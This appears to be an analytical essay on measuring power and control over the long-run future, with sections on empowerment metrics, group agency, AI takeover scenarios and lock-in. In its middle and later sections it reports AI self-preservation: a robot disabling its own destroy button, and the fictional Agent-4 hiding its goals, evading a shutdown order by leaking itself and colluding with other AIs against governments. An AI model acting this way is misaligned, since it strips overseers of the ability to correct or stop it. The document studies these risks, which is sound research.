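In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*. It is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow. One bit answers a yes-or-no question. If a person has four buttons and each reliably opens a different door, knowing which button she pressed tells us which door is open, so she has 2 bits of empowerment. If all four buttons open the same door, she has none. If she has two buttons, and each opens its own door 90% of the time and the other door 10% of the time, she has about 0.53 bits.

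Empowerment doesn't depend on how much anyone values the states an agent can reach. Someone who can set a screen to any of a million patterns has about 20 bits of empowerment, while someone who can choose between war and peace has 1 bit.

POWER, a measure Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes account of how much an agent values the outcomes it can reach. A state's POWER is how well an agent starting there would do on average if its goal were drawn at random from a chosen distribution and it followed the best policy for that goal. If every outcome gets a random value between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only one outcome gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can reach two can take the better one and gets 2/3, and in general an agent that can reach *n* gets *n*/(*n* + 1). Turner and colleagues proved that under certain distributions of goals, the best policy for most goals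 favours states that leave more options open. This is a formal version of the argument that AI systems would seek power whatever their goals.

Oberman objects that POWER counts luck as control, because someone who gets good outcomes whatever she does has high POWER even though she controls nothing. If her only possible outcome were always worth 0.9, she would score 0.9, while someone who could choose freely among three ordinary outcomes would score 0.75.

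Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on how many goals a person can reach and how reliably. A goal is a set of states, such as those in which a certain door is open. For each possible goal, one estimates the probability *p* that the person would reach it if she tried, then calculates

power = log₂(*p*₁^*ζ* + *p*₂^*ζ* + *p*₃^*ζ* + …)

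The exponent *ζ* is greater than 1 (the table uses 2), so a reliable route to one goal counts for more than unreliable routes to several.

| What the person can do | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Reach either of two goals for certain | 2 | 1 bit |
| Reach any one of four goals with probability 1/2 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Nothing, because one outcome is certain | 1 | 0 bits |
| Nothing, because chance picks one of four outcomes | 1/4 | −2 bits |
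| Reach any one of 100 goals with probability 1/5 | 4 | 2 bits |

With an exponent of 1, the people in the first two rows would both have 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham argue for an exponent of 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can choose any of four outcomes with certainty has 2 bits, and a person whose outcome is chosen at random from the same four has −2 bits.

Some of these comparisons are odd. The person in the second row can double the probability of any one of the four outcomes she chooses, compared with chance, but she scores the same as someone who can't change anything. That is defensible if the aim is to measure control, since she can't rely on getting any of them. But by the same reasoning the person in the last row controls nothing, and she scores highest. A formula that lets the number of outcomes make up for low reliability also needs a minimum standard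 of reliability if it is to identify who is in control.

Heitzig and Potham's measure has the advantage of depending on what the person knows. If she faces two unlabelled buttons that open different doors, she has 1 bit of empowerment, because her presses determine which door opens. But she has only an even chance of opening the door she wants, so her power on that measure is −1 bit. Labelling the buttons raises her power to 1 bit. The president in Case 1 is like someone facing unlabelled buttons if she can't tell what the documents she signs will do.

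More options can also reduce power if people make mistakes. Under Heitzig and Potham's model of human error, someone who picks the option she wants 95% of the time from a menu of two would do so 53% of the time from a menu of 19, and 17% of the time from a menu of 100. Her power would be about 0.9 bits with two options, 2.4 bits with 19 and 1.5 bits with 100, and a menu of 19 would give her the most power.

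They also tested the measure in a simulation of a robot and a person on a small grid. A locked door blocked the person's way, and the robot's only objective was to increase the person's power, counting every open square as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is good evidence that the measure can detect a gain in control, though the test had only one person, one door and known rules.

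### Combining people and years

A measure for one person doesn't say how to compare a dictatorship with a democracy. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine the powers of many people, *I*₁, *I*₂ and so on, into one score:

combined power = −log₂(2^(−*ξI*₁) + 2^(−*ξI*₂) + …)

The larger *ξ* is, the more weight the least powerful people get. Take *ξ* = 1 and two people with 1 bit each, which is one reliable choice between two goals. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2, so their combined power is 0 bits. If one of them loses that choice, her term rises to 1, and the sum stays above 1 however powerful the other becomes, so no gain to him can make up for her loss. With *ξ* = 3, gains to seven other people who started with 1 bit each couldn't make up for it. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to everyone else alive would take a *ξ* of about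 33.

On this measure, the dictatorship in Case 2 scores much worse than a democracy. But every additional person adds a positive term to the sum, so the score also falls whenever the population grows, however free the additional people are. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their approach is likely to run into questions of population ethics. Those questions would be hard to avoid when comparing civilisations of different sizes.

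The score also includes only humans, so it can rise while AI systems gain control. Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot built to increase human power might do research that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping. In one of their examples, the robot can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Under most of the conditions they consider, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently end its help. By the test of who can dismiss whom, those people have lost an important kind of control to the robot.

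Heitzig and Potham score the future by adding up the scores of successive moments, with extra weight on moments when people have little power and less weight on later ones. At a discount of 1% a year, the year 500 years from now would have about 0.7% of the weight of the present year. A severe enough collapse in people's power that far ahead would still matter, because the weight on a moment grows exponentially as power falls. In the simplest version of the formula, a fall of eight bits multiplies the weight by 256, which more than offsets the discount.

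They combine people first and then years, but note that the order could be reversed. The order would matter if two parties took turns in power. Combining people first would count control as unequal at every moment, while combining years first would give the two parties roughly equal control over the whole period.

### Futures that can't be ranked

All these formulas reduce what a person can do to one number. Oberman instead starts from the set of futures a person could bring about. One position is at least as powerful as another if its set contains every future in the other's set. Equivalently, its holder could do at least as well whatever her goals were, so the comparison doesn't require choosing a distribution of goals.

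Often neither person's set of options contains the other's. Oberman's example is a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere. Each can do things the other can't, so ranking them requires a judgement about which things matter more. Measures that never fall when a set grows all agree with the ranking by sets wherever there is one, so they can disagree only about pairs where neither set contains the other. Heitzig and Potham's measure can fall when options are added if people make mistakes.

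The number of pairs without a ranking grows quickly with the number of outcomes. If there are 10 possible outcomes, and two positions each include or exclude every outcome at random with equal probability, the probability that one set contains the other is 2 × (3/4)^10 − (1/2)^10, or about 11%. With 20 outcomes it is 0.6%. Real positions aren't random, and wealth or military strength tends to add many options at once, so rankings are probably more common than this. But in Bales's future where humans keep most of the Earth's resources and AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy, comparing sets may not rank the two groups. The AI systems can decide what happens to billions of stars, but if human weapons keep them away from the Earth, there are futures that only humans can choose.

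### What the numbers depend on

Critics of Turner and colleagues' theorems, including the philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney, argue that the results depend heavily on the chosen spread of goals. Heitzig and Potham give each possible goal equal weight, which avoids guessing what people want, but they still have to decide what counts as one goal. Someone who controls a screen with a million possible patterns has 20 bits of power if each pattern is a separate goal, but none if showing any pattern counts as a single goal. In the second case, a person who chooses between war and peace has more power than the person controlling the screen. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem, and one of their remedies is to make every state a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

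Luck can affect their measure too, if the goals overlap. Suppose the list includes eight good things that will happen whatever a person does, such as the sun rising and the tide coming in. All eight are certain, so her power is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, though she controls none of them. The 2025 paper suggests using a list on which every possible history fulfils exactly one goal, which would correctly give her 0 bits.

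All the measures describe what an agent could do, whether or not it does it, so their results depend heavily on how one decides what it could do. POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Anyone with a keyboard could in principle type out the design for a cure for cancer, so on that assumption nearly everyone can cure cancer. Heitzig and Potham's allowance for human error removes this problem, but it makes the result depend on a model of how people think. Oberman's guaranteed value assumes the most damaging adviser possible, so it measures how exposed a person is but not what is likely to happen to her.

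### Shares of control don't add up to one

In Case 6, humans and AI systems each have a veto. Both indices give each side one half, because the only winning coalition includes both. These scores don't mean that each side has half the control, since neither can bring about a change that the other opposes. Each side has 100% control if we measure the ability to block decisions, for a total of 200%, but zero if we measure the ability to pass them alone. Adding three more parties with vetoes would raise the total blocking power to 500% and leave the ability to pass decisions alone at zero.

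The veto is more useful to a party that likes things as they are than to one that wants change, because the first can get what it wants by refusing every proposal. Humans who wanted to preserve the present world would therefore do better in Case 6 than AI systems that wanted to transform it, even though the rules are the same for both.

According to Petróczy, the United States has 16.49% of the votes on the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble. Its Banzhaf index is 23.26% on ordinary decisions, which need 50% of the votes, but 2.90% on some major decisions, which need 85%. Yet the United States can block any of those major decisions by itself, because the other 190 members have only 83.51% of the votes between them. Japan has 6.14% of the votes and can't block them alone, but its index on them is also 2.90%.

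This happens because the index is a share. When a decision needs 85%, the few coalitions that win usually have hardly any votes to spare, so many members are critical to them. As more members gain the ability to block, each one's share of the total shrinks. A higher threshold also makes it harder for the institution to decide. Petróczy calculates that 26% of possible coalitions could pass a decision at a threshold of 58%, compared with about half at 50%. Members can therefore have a great deal of power over one another but little ability to achieve anything together.

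Heitzig and Potham's units don't solve this. One person's power over unrelated matters adds up, so 2 bits over one matter and 3 over another make 5, but the combined power of several people doesn't add up this way. If two people each have a reliable choice between two goals on each of two separate matters, then with *ξ* = 1 their combined power is 0 bits on each matter taken alone, but 1 bit on the two together.

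Coalitions can have control that doesn't show up in their members' individual shares, however those shares are divided. For example, Ann and Carol can pass any motion if they agree, but neither can do so alone.

### Measuring over centuries

Calculating any of these numbers for a civilisation would require a list of its possible states and the probability that each action would move it from one state to another. No one has such a model for next year's economy, let alone for the year 2500. Discounting keeps the calculation from depending entirely on guesses about the distant future, but only by giving that future less weight. A precise number of bits for humanity's control over the next 500 years would mostly reflect the modeller's assumptions.

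Long horizons also make small influences more important. Oberman calculates that if an outside influence diverted 5% of what happened at each step, a person could lose at most half of the total value over an effective horizon of 10 steps. Over 100 steps, diverting only 0.5% at each step gives the same limit. The limit rises quickly with the horizon because diversions accumulate and an early one can affect everything after it. Actual losses may be much smaller, but an influence too weak to detect in any one year might still change where a civilisation ended up. That would amount to control only if the changes accumulated in a direction that someone had chosen and could have chosen differently.

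The ranking by sets needs much less information. Compare the citizens in Case 4 before and after the AIs delete the clause that lets citizens amend the charter. With the clause, the citizens could reach every future that they can reach without it, by leaving the charter alone. We can therefore conclude that the deletion reduces their power over the year 2500, though not by how much, even if we don't know what their descendants will want or what technology will exist.

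This reasoning assumes that other people would respond the same way in both situations, but sometimes they wouldn't. A government that can't break its promises may get treaties that it couldn't get otherwise. Heitzig and Potham prove a related result for a perfectly rational person dealing with a robot that can bind itself to a course of action. If the robot commits in advance to what it would have done anyway, the person's power never falls, and it usually rises because she can plan around what the robot will do. The AIs in Case 4 would likewise have fewer options under a charter that they couldn't rewrite, and the citizens would probably have more.

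## Deciding when many holders count as one controller

No single citizen in Case 4 can amend the charter, so if anyone controls it, the citizens control it together. A parliament, a company's shareholders or a thousand copies of an AI system could hold control in the same way. But a group can be in control only if it can make choices, which takes more than many people wanting something.

### Groups that act as agents

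The best-known theory of how a group can be an agent in its own right comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011). As List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* summarises the theory, an agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on the basis of both. A person who thinks there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to fetch it meets these conditions. So does a company that expects demand to rise, aims for profit and builds a factory.

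List argues that if we can't explain what a company does without ascribing aims to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking that the company itself has aims, and not only its managers. Economists explain firms this way, and scholars of international relations explain states this way. Ascribing aims to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, as a group, doesn't help explain what they do. List also excludes striking workers and villagers who cooperate on a public good, because he thinks the individuals are still the agents, even if they share intentions. Members of a group agent can disagree, even bitterly, as long as ascribing aims to the group still explains what it does.

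A group has more trouble than a person holding a single consistent set of beliefs. Suppose the three members of a safety board must decide whether to release an AI system. They agree that they should release it only if it is both safe and useful.

| | Safe (*p*) | Useful (*q*) | Safe and useful (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
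| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but one majority believes the system is safe, another believes it is useful, and another believes it isn't both. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. List describes the same pattern in a court of three judges, where a majority could find that each of the two conditions for a verdict holds while a different majority votes against the verdict.

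Changing the voting threshold won't help. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved a general impossibility theorem, and the board shows why it holds. Suppose the board counts its members equally and decides every proposition by the same rule, based only on how many members accept it. Suppose it must also accept either each proposition or its negation, but not both. Two members accept "safe" and one accepts "not safe", so the rule must either let two votes win and one lose, or let one win and two lose. In the first case, the board accepts *p* and *q* separately but rejects "*p* and *q*". In the second, it accepts "*p* and *q*" but rejects *p*.

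To act as a unit, the board has to relax one of these requirements. It could vote only on safety and usefulness and let those votes settle the decision, in which case it would release the system. It could vote only on release and give no official reasons, in which case it wouldn't. Or it could let one member decide. Each procedure gives the staff a coherent policy, but the policies differ, so whoever chooses the procedure determines whether the system is released.

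Members can also manipulate the procedure. If the board votes on the reasons, Tom can block the release by voting that the system is unsafe, although he thinks it is safe. The board then votes two to one that the system is unsafe. The board would look like a single agent from outside and meet List's conditions, but Tom would be controlling this decision.

### Whether humanity can be in control

Chin and colleagues apply their "set and get" definition of control to looser groups than List's. Their examples include research communities spread over several continents and the mathematicians who published as Nicolas Bourbaki, united by a shared ideal of rigour. The largest group they consider is humanity, which has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. Its goals emerge as billions of people argue, trade and imitate one another.

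By List's standard, humanity looks more like the pedestrians than the company. Chin and colleagues nevertheless think humanity sometimes behaves like a single entity. For example, people detected that industrial chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer began to recover.

The ozone ban looks like control, since governments could have left the chemicals in use and the ban had the effect they wanted. But it was control over one problem, and the governments that exercised it were group agents. Chin and colleagues also mention the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, as an agreement among a large part of humanity. Global emissions kept rising after it, so people can reach an agreement without controlling the result. Their broader claim, that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history, fits badly with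 their view that no one sets humanity's goals. If a goal emerges without anyone choosing it, people control it only if they could have changed it.

Some accounts of groups require even less. According to *Collectivities without Intention*, people form a collectivity if they depend on one another to achieve a shared goal or fundamental interest, whether or not they realise it. Humanity probably qualifies, because no country can avoid a nuclear winter alone. But mutual dependence isn't enough for control, because it doesn't give people a way to choose together.

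Political philosophers have looked for a way for a people to rule itself without being a group agent. Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, argue that citizens rule themselves when state policy expresses their *joint intentions*. People jointly intend to do something if each aims for the group to do it, each has a plan to contribute that is compatible with the others' plans, and most would carry out their part only if they thought enough others would do the same. If two people paint a house blue together, one doing the front and back and the other the sides, they are joint authors of its colour, though neither could have settled it alone.

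In their work on the value of democracy, Lovett and Zuehl accept that no individual citizen controls what the state does. They deliberately avoid the idea of a group agent called "The People", because such an agent would have a will distinct from any citizen's, and they find it mysterious why its autonomy would matter to the citizens.

A group must have real options to count as a controller. The labourers who built the pyramids couldn't together decide to build cubes or go home, because anyone who started organising the others would have been executed. Similarly, billions of people might all prefer a slower race to build AI and still not control its speed, if they had no way to act on that preference together.

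People can also lack options when they get what they vote for. Lovett and Zuehl imagine a country that elects a right-wing party, where a foreign power would have launched a coup if the Communists had won. They think this impairs the voters' joint authorship. The voters don't control who governs them, since they couldn't have had the Communists instead.

### Majorities without a single will

Even citizens with real options may have no collective preference. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, gives the example of a country at war that can escalate, make peace or carry on as before. Suppose the citizens divide into three equal groups with these rankings:

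| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Escalate | Peace | Carry on |
| Doves | Peace | Carry on | Escalate |
| Centrists | Carry on | Escalate | Peace |

Two-thirds prefer escalation to peace, two-thirds prefer peace to carrying on, and two-thirds prefer carrying on to escalation. Whichever of these the government chooses, two-thirds would prefer a specific alternative.

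This pattern, known as Condorcet's paradox, may be common. If people are choosing a single number, such as a tax rate, and each prefers numbers closer to their favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. But if they are dividing a budget among three purposes, some majority almost always prefers a different division. The political scientist William Riker concluded that the "will of the people" often doesn't exist.

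Ingham thinks this is a bigger problem for governments that are supposed to respond to the public than for citizens who decide policy themselves. In Case 4, for example, if the AIs had to work out what the public wanted, they could choose any of the three war policies and point to a majority that preferred it to one of the others. A right to amend the charter doesn't depend on there being a public will to discover, because the vote settles the matter.

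But the citizens would also need control of the agenda. Suppose the AIs put two policies to a vote, then put the winner against the third. If everyone votes sincerely, the policy that enters last always wins. Carrying on wins if the first vote is between escalation and peace, and escalation wins if the first vote is between peace and carrying on. The AIs could therefore choose the war policy even if they counted every vote correctly.

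Ingham argues in *Rule by Multiple Majorities* that several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time. This is consistent with the rule that two rivals can't both reliably get their way on the same matter. Any two majorities share at least one voter, who can't vote for two policies at once, so they can never both unite behind incompatible policies. The citizens can therefore be in control without being an agent or having a single will, as long as any majority that united behind a policy would get it.

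The statement "humans are in control" can mean that people in general can choose the course of events, that some smaller group can, or only that humans rather than AIs make the decisions. One of these can be true while another is false.

| Future | People in general can choose | A smaller group can choose | Humans make most decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator with obedient AIs (Case 2) | No | Yes | No |
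| AIs under a charter that citizens can amend (Case 4) | Yes, if amendments work | No | No |
| Rival states with human officials, none able to steer | No | No | Yes |

A law requiring a human to make every important decision would guarantee only the last column, so it could still lead to a future that no human had chosen.

### When AI systems count as one

Counting programs can give too few or too many AI controllers. Two copies of the same model that negotiate for rival firms are opponents if each pursues its own firm's goals, so they don't form one controller. Conversely, copies with different owners can share a goal that none of the owners gave them.

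AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario about mergers and rivalries between AI systems. One of them, an American system called Agent-4, secretly has its own long-term goals. When the US government orders its shutdown, Agent-4 leaks the files needed to run it and writes to political leaders around the world. More than a dozen governments refuse American inspections and begin using it, each believing it can shut the system down if Agent-4 ever works against the national interest. Counted by owner, there would be more than a dozen national systems. But the copies share the same goals, and Agent-4 is confident that no owner can change them, so the copies would be on the same side in a conflict with the governments.

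Shared goals don't guarantee reliable joint action. Suppose a thousand copies of an agent each do their part in a plan with probability 99.9%, independently. A plan that needs all of them works only about 37% of the time, whereas one that can tolerate ten failures works almost every time. Real copies probably wouldn't fail independently, since an argument or a fault that turned one of them might turn many. Their similarity makes a large population of copies less secure than the calculation suggests, but it also lets them act alike without exchanging messages.

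How the holders are organised also matters. *Collective Wisdom* treats a central bank's monetary policy committee as a plausible candidate for a minimal kind of agent because, unlike a crowd, it has a procedure for forming collective judgments. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face fell somewhere between a crowd and such a committee. One of them acted as a coordinator, but individual agents' interest in learning how the test worked explains much of what they did, so they look more like List's cooperating villagers than a company.

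Systems with different goals can form one controller if they have strong enough reasons to stay together. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 allies with Deep-1, a Chinese system with different goals, and they create a joint entity out of hundreds of thousands of copies of both. Each would do best by cooperating while that was useful and then betraying the other, but neither can seize power alone, so the alliance holds. They act as one against the human governments, but they are still two parties with opposed interests over how to share what they win.

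"AIs are in control" is therefore as ambiguous as the same statement about humans. It can mean that one system or a united group of systems can choose the future, or only that AIs make the decisions, as they might in Case 3 without anyone choosing the future.

### Each side in its own domain

A multipolar outcome is one in which several powers persist and none dominates the rest. In the simplest kind, each rules its own territory. For example, at the end of the AI Futures Project's scenario, three AIs have divided the universe beyond Earth. Deep-2 gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and an American system called Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about Earth and leave it alone.

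This future has several controllers, each over a different region, and none over the whole, so whether humans or AIs are in control depends on the region. The humans whom Elara-3 serves control Earth, but in three-quarters of space humans have no say and never will.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* draws an analogy between AI and the Scramble for Africa, in which several technologically superior powers treated a continent as something to exploit. No European state controlled all of Africa, but Africans still lost control. People caught between several powerful AI systems could likewise lose control to all of them together, even if no single system ruled.

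The division between humans and AIs counts as shared control only if neither side can redraw the border alone. If the AIs could take Earth whenever they liked, the humans would control it only within limits the AIs set. The number of controllers would also change if one side's activity determined what was possible on the other side, for example if AI structures around the sun reduced the light reaching Earth.

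### Mutual vetoes

In Case 6, the humans and the AIs each hold a veto, so neither group can control the future alone. They can control it together, and the question is whether they then count as one controller or as two parties that sometimes agree.

Giving every member a veto keeps a group consistent but leaves it without a view, and so unable to choose, whenever its members disagree. If the safety board accepted a proposition only when all three members did, it would never contradict itself. But it would accept none of the propositions in the table, or their denials, so it would have no view on safety, usefulness or release.

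Humans and AIs could count as one controller if they had a way to reach decisions that some of them disliked, such as trading concessions or accepting an arbitrator's ruling, and both then carried those decisions out. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* treats groups with human and AI members as an additional kind of agency. A scheme that labels controllers only as human or AI would have no category for a mixed group in control of the future.

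If the two sides usually deadlock, control depends on what happens when they do nothing. Suppose AIs produce 10% of the world's output, their output doubles every decade while human output stays level, and any limit on this growth needs both sides' consent. After 50 years, the AIs produce 78% of the total. The AIs could ensure this by vetoing every limit, and the humans' veto would be useless because the growth needs no approval. Since the AIs could also agree to a limit the humans wanted, they alone control whether the growth continues. If the growth instead needed a new permit from both sides every year, the humans alone would control whether it continues.

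### A binding treaty

The powers in the AI Futures Project's scenario don't trust one another to keep to their division of space, so the three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Factories make new chips that can run only Consensus-1, and within a year it runs on most of the world's AI chips. The scenario compares Consensus-1 to a government, which people accept because it stops their neighbours from stealing.

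Who controls the future after that depends on how much Consensus-1 can decide and whether anyone can change its instructions. If the three AIs can rewrite the terms by agreement, they still control the division jointly, each with a veto. If they can't, and Consensus-1 only applies the terms, they controlled the division on the day they settled it and no one has controlled it since. Lovett and Zuehl give a similar example, a perfect algorithm for writing laws that leaves everybody equally powerless. They think citizens lose something valuable by adopting it, even though the laws are just.

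Consensus-1 would become the sole controller if it could interpret the terms as it liked, because no party would be strong enough to overrule it. In the story, its designers aren't entirely sure they gave it the goals they intended. An enforcement system powerful enough to bind every party could also rule them, so it matters who can inspect and amend it.

It also matters who agreed. In one scenario, the United States, China and a few other countries with large computing resources sign a treaty that is publicly about arms control but includes a secret deal over space. Only top US officials know about the deal, and China's leaders are unaware of it even though their own AI negotiated it. Calling this a treaty between humans and AIs would credit humanity with a choice that a few officials made.

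### Rivals that hold each other in check

Before the treaty, only fear restrains the rivals. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have gained influence over several countries' weapons and helped terrorists develop viruses, but they put their own chance of taking over the world at only 10%. The United States would probably win a war against them, but with terrible losses. Each side can ruin the others' plans but can't carry out its own against their resistance, so although the rivals control armies and territories, none of them controls the long-run future.

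This differs from Case 6 because no rule gives anyone a veto. The check lasts only as long as the powers stay roughly matched, and a lead in computing might end it. Elara-3 could become capable enough to defeat the others easily, which is one reason they prefer to bargain now. From the stalemate alone, an outsider couldn't tell whether it would end in a division of territory, a treaty or one side's victory, so "no controller" may be accurate for only a few months and not for the eventual outcome.

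The scenario is weak evidence about which of these is likely. Its author, Steven, thinks a collapse into world war was also plausible and chose the treaty partly because it was easier to model. He also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected many nations' interests, but ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether he failed to imagine a workable version or whether powers in this position tend to end up under a single enforcer.

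## Checking whether control will last

If one of the rivals in that stalemate won and could decide every important matter on Earth, it would control the present, but it would control the year 3000 only if its choices stayed in force. If it were likely to fall within a decade, its successors could reverse those choices. Controlling the long-run future therefore requires either lasting power or an act whose effects continue after the power is gone.

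The philosopher Christian Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that anyone can bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground and be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years. That object won't matter to anyone. Laws, institutions and values matter more, but later people can undo them. Tarsney also points out that a change makes a lasting difference only if the world would otherwise have stayed as it was. A ruler who bans a weapon has little effect on the distant future if later governments would have banned it anyway.

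### The arithmetic of staying in power

Suppose a ruler has the same chance *r* of losing control each year. Her chance of keeping it for *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. If *r* is 0.1%, that chance drops below 90% after about 105 years and reaches 50% after about 693 years, which is the half-life of her control.

That would be very secure by historical standards. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* describes a study of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE, whose reigns ended at a constant rate with a half-life of 10 years. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reports that Samuel Arbesman found a similar pattern in 41 empires, which lasted 220 years on average.

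| Holder | Yearly risk of losing control | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese emperor | 6.7% | 10 years | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Empire | 0.45% | 152 years | 1% | Practically zero |
| Very secure ruler | 0.1% | 693 years | 37% | Practically zero |
| One-in-a-million risk | 0.0001% | 693,000 years | 99.9% | 37% |
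| One-in-9.5-million risk | 0.00001% | 6.6 million years | 99.99% | 90% |

For control to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk of losing it must be near one in ten million, about 43,000 times lower than the average empire's.

The risk may change over time, but there is little historical evidence that it falls. An article in Resilience used a larger set of states and found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then stayed high. Anyone who expects a government to last a million years has to explain why it would be so different from these states.

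### What lock-in means

By the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), an event locks in a feature of the long-run future if people faced notable uncertainty about that feature beforehand and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability afterwards. These are the probabilities an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations.

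Lock-in can happen without anyone being in control. Human extinction is one example. In another, independent groups send settlers into space in different directions, and global coordination becomes permanently impossible. Lock-in makes the future more predictable, whereas control depends on whether someone could have chosen a different future.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) instead calls a future locked in when its key aspects are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it requires deciding who has which options, which is difficult when someone has built an agent to dislike certain changes. For example, an AI guardian of a constitution might be physically able to rewrite the text but never want to. They admit that their own definition treats a person who rashly freezes society around his current opinions much like a society that has reflected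 for centuries, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind.

### Building an institution that lasts

Their main claim is that AGI, by which they mean human-level AI that costs no more than human labour, would make extremely stable institutions feasible. To support this, they have to show that such an institution could remember its goals, act on them and survive.

Written records preserve goals poorly, because nobody can ask, for example, the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they had never heard of. With AGI, an institution's founders could store a mind that understood their goals in detail and start a fresh copy whenever a hard question came up. Digital error correction would keep the stored copy exact. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit and use the majority value. If each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of flipping between checks, the majority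 will be wrong about three times in a million with three copies, and about once in 100 million with five. The computer repairs the faulty copies at each check, so errors don't build up. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor could destroy every bit in a computer at once, so the institution would also keep copies on several continents and eventually on other planets.

The institution also needs agents who will pursue the stored goals. Governments today rely on people, who also want status, safety and money. AI systems could in principle want only what the institution wants, if their builders solved the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues argue that founders would face an easier version of this problem than a company racing its competitors, because human-level systems would be enough. The systems' goals would need to be close to the founders' goals but not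 necessarily identical. A dominant institution could also ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive. If nobody solves even this easier problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, unless people hold back from building them.

Error correction protects data from damage, but it doesn't stop an AI's goals from shifting as it learns. A system that had run an economy for a century might have picked up new goals. The institution could reset such systems often and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For a major decision, it could start many copies of the original system, give each the evidence in a different order and compare their answers. It could avoid any subject on which the copies kept disagreeing, or halt philosophy and technology altogether. But a civilisation that halted technology before it could leave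 the Earth would eventually die out when the planet became uninhabitable.

Finally, the institution has to survive disasters and enemies. Ord estimates the risk that natural disasters will cause human extinction or permanent collapse at one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of avoiding both for a million years. But large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mostly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, and AI systems with nuclear power wouldn't need crops. Soldiers who shared the institution's goals also wouldn't join a coup.

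### How much dominance it takes

Foreign conquest is harder to rule out. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other states defeated it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore assume an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance. Such an institution might arise if a large majority of the world's powers agreed to set it up and armed it well enough to defend itself.

To show that such an institution could prevent rebellion, they imagine it assigning one AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year per person. A thousandfold fall in price would reduce that to about $88 a year. This would take one to four decades at the historical rates they cite, although current chips are approaching physical limits. They think much less surveillance would probably do, because the institution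 would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from escaping into space to found one.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such lasting control is feasible, but don't claim that it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. Most people might also reach similar values after enough reflection, which would make it matter less who was in charge. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that control could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating. They think the case is solid that goals could be stored and disruption prevented, but are less sure that AI systems would keep pursuing the goals faithfully. That uncertainty matters a great deal, because control is likely to last a million years only if the yearly risk of every safeguard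 against drift failing together is tiny.

### Rulers who could change course and don't

The word "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave. The philosopher William MacAskill objects in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that this leaves out some central cases. People in power might keep shaping society in a certain way indefinitely, although they could change their minds at any time. The dictator in Case 2 may be an example, since his AIs would obey if he reversed his orders, but he never does.

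MacAskill prefers to speak of "persistent path-dependence". An event has it if it could easily have gone differently, if its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and if those effects predictably change how good the future is. Besides institutions run by AGI, and rulers who never die, he describes several ways this could happen:

- Rulers could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on a population that he had designed to support him.
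- People could edit their own minds. A zealot might make himself unable to doubt his religion.
- Defence could become much easier than attack, especially between star systems, so that whoever settled a region first could hold it indefinitely. No single power would have to rule everyone.
- Civilisation could run out of major things to invent, and so lose one of the main causes of past upheavals.

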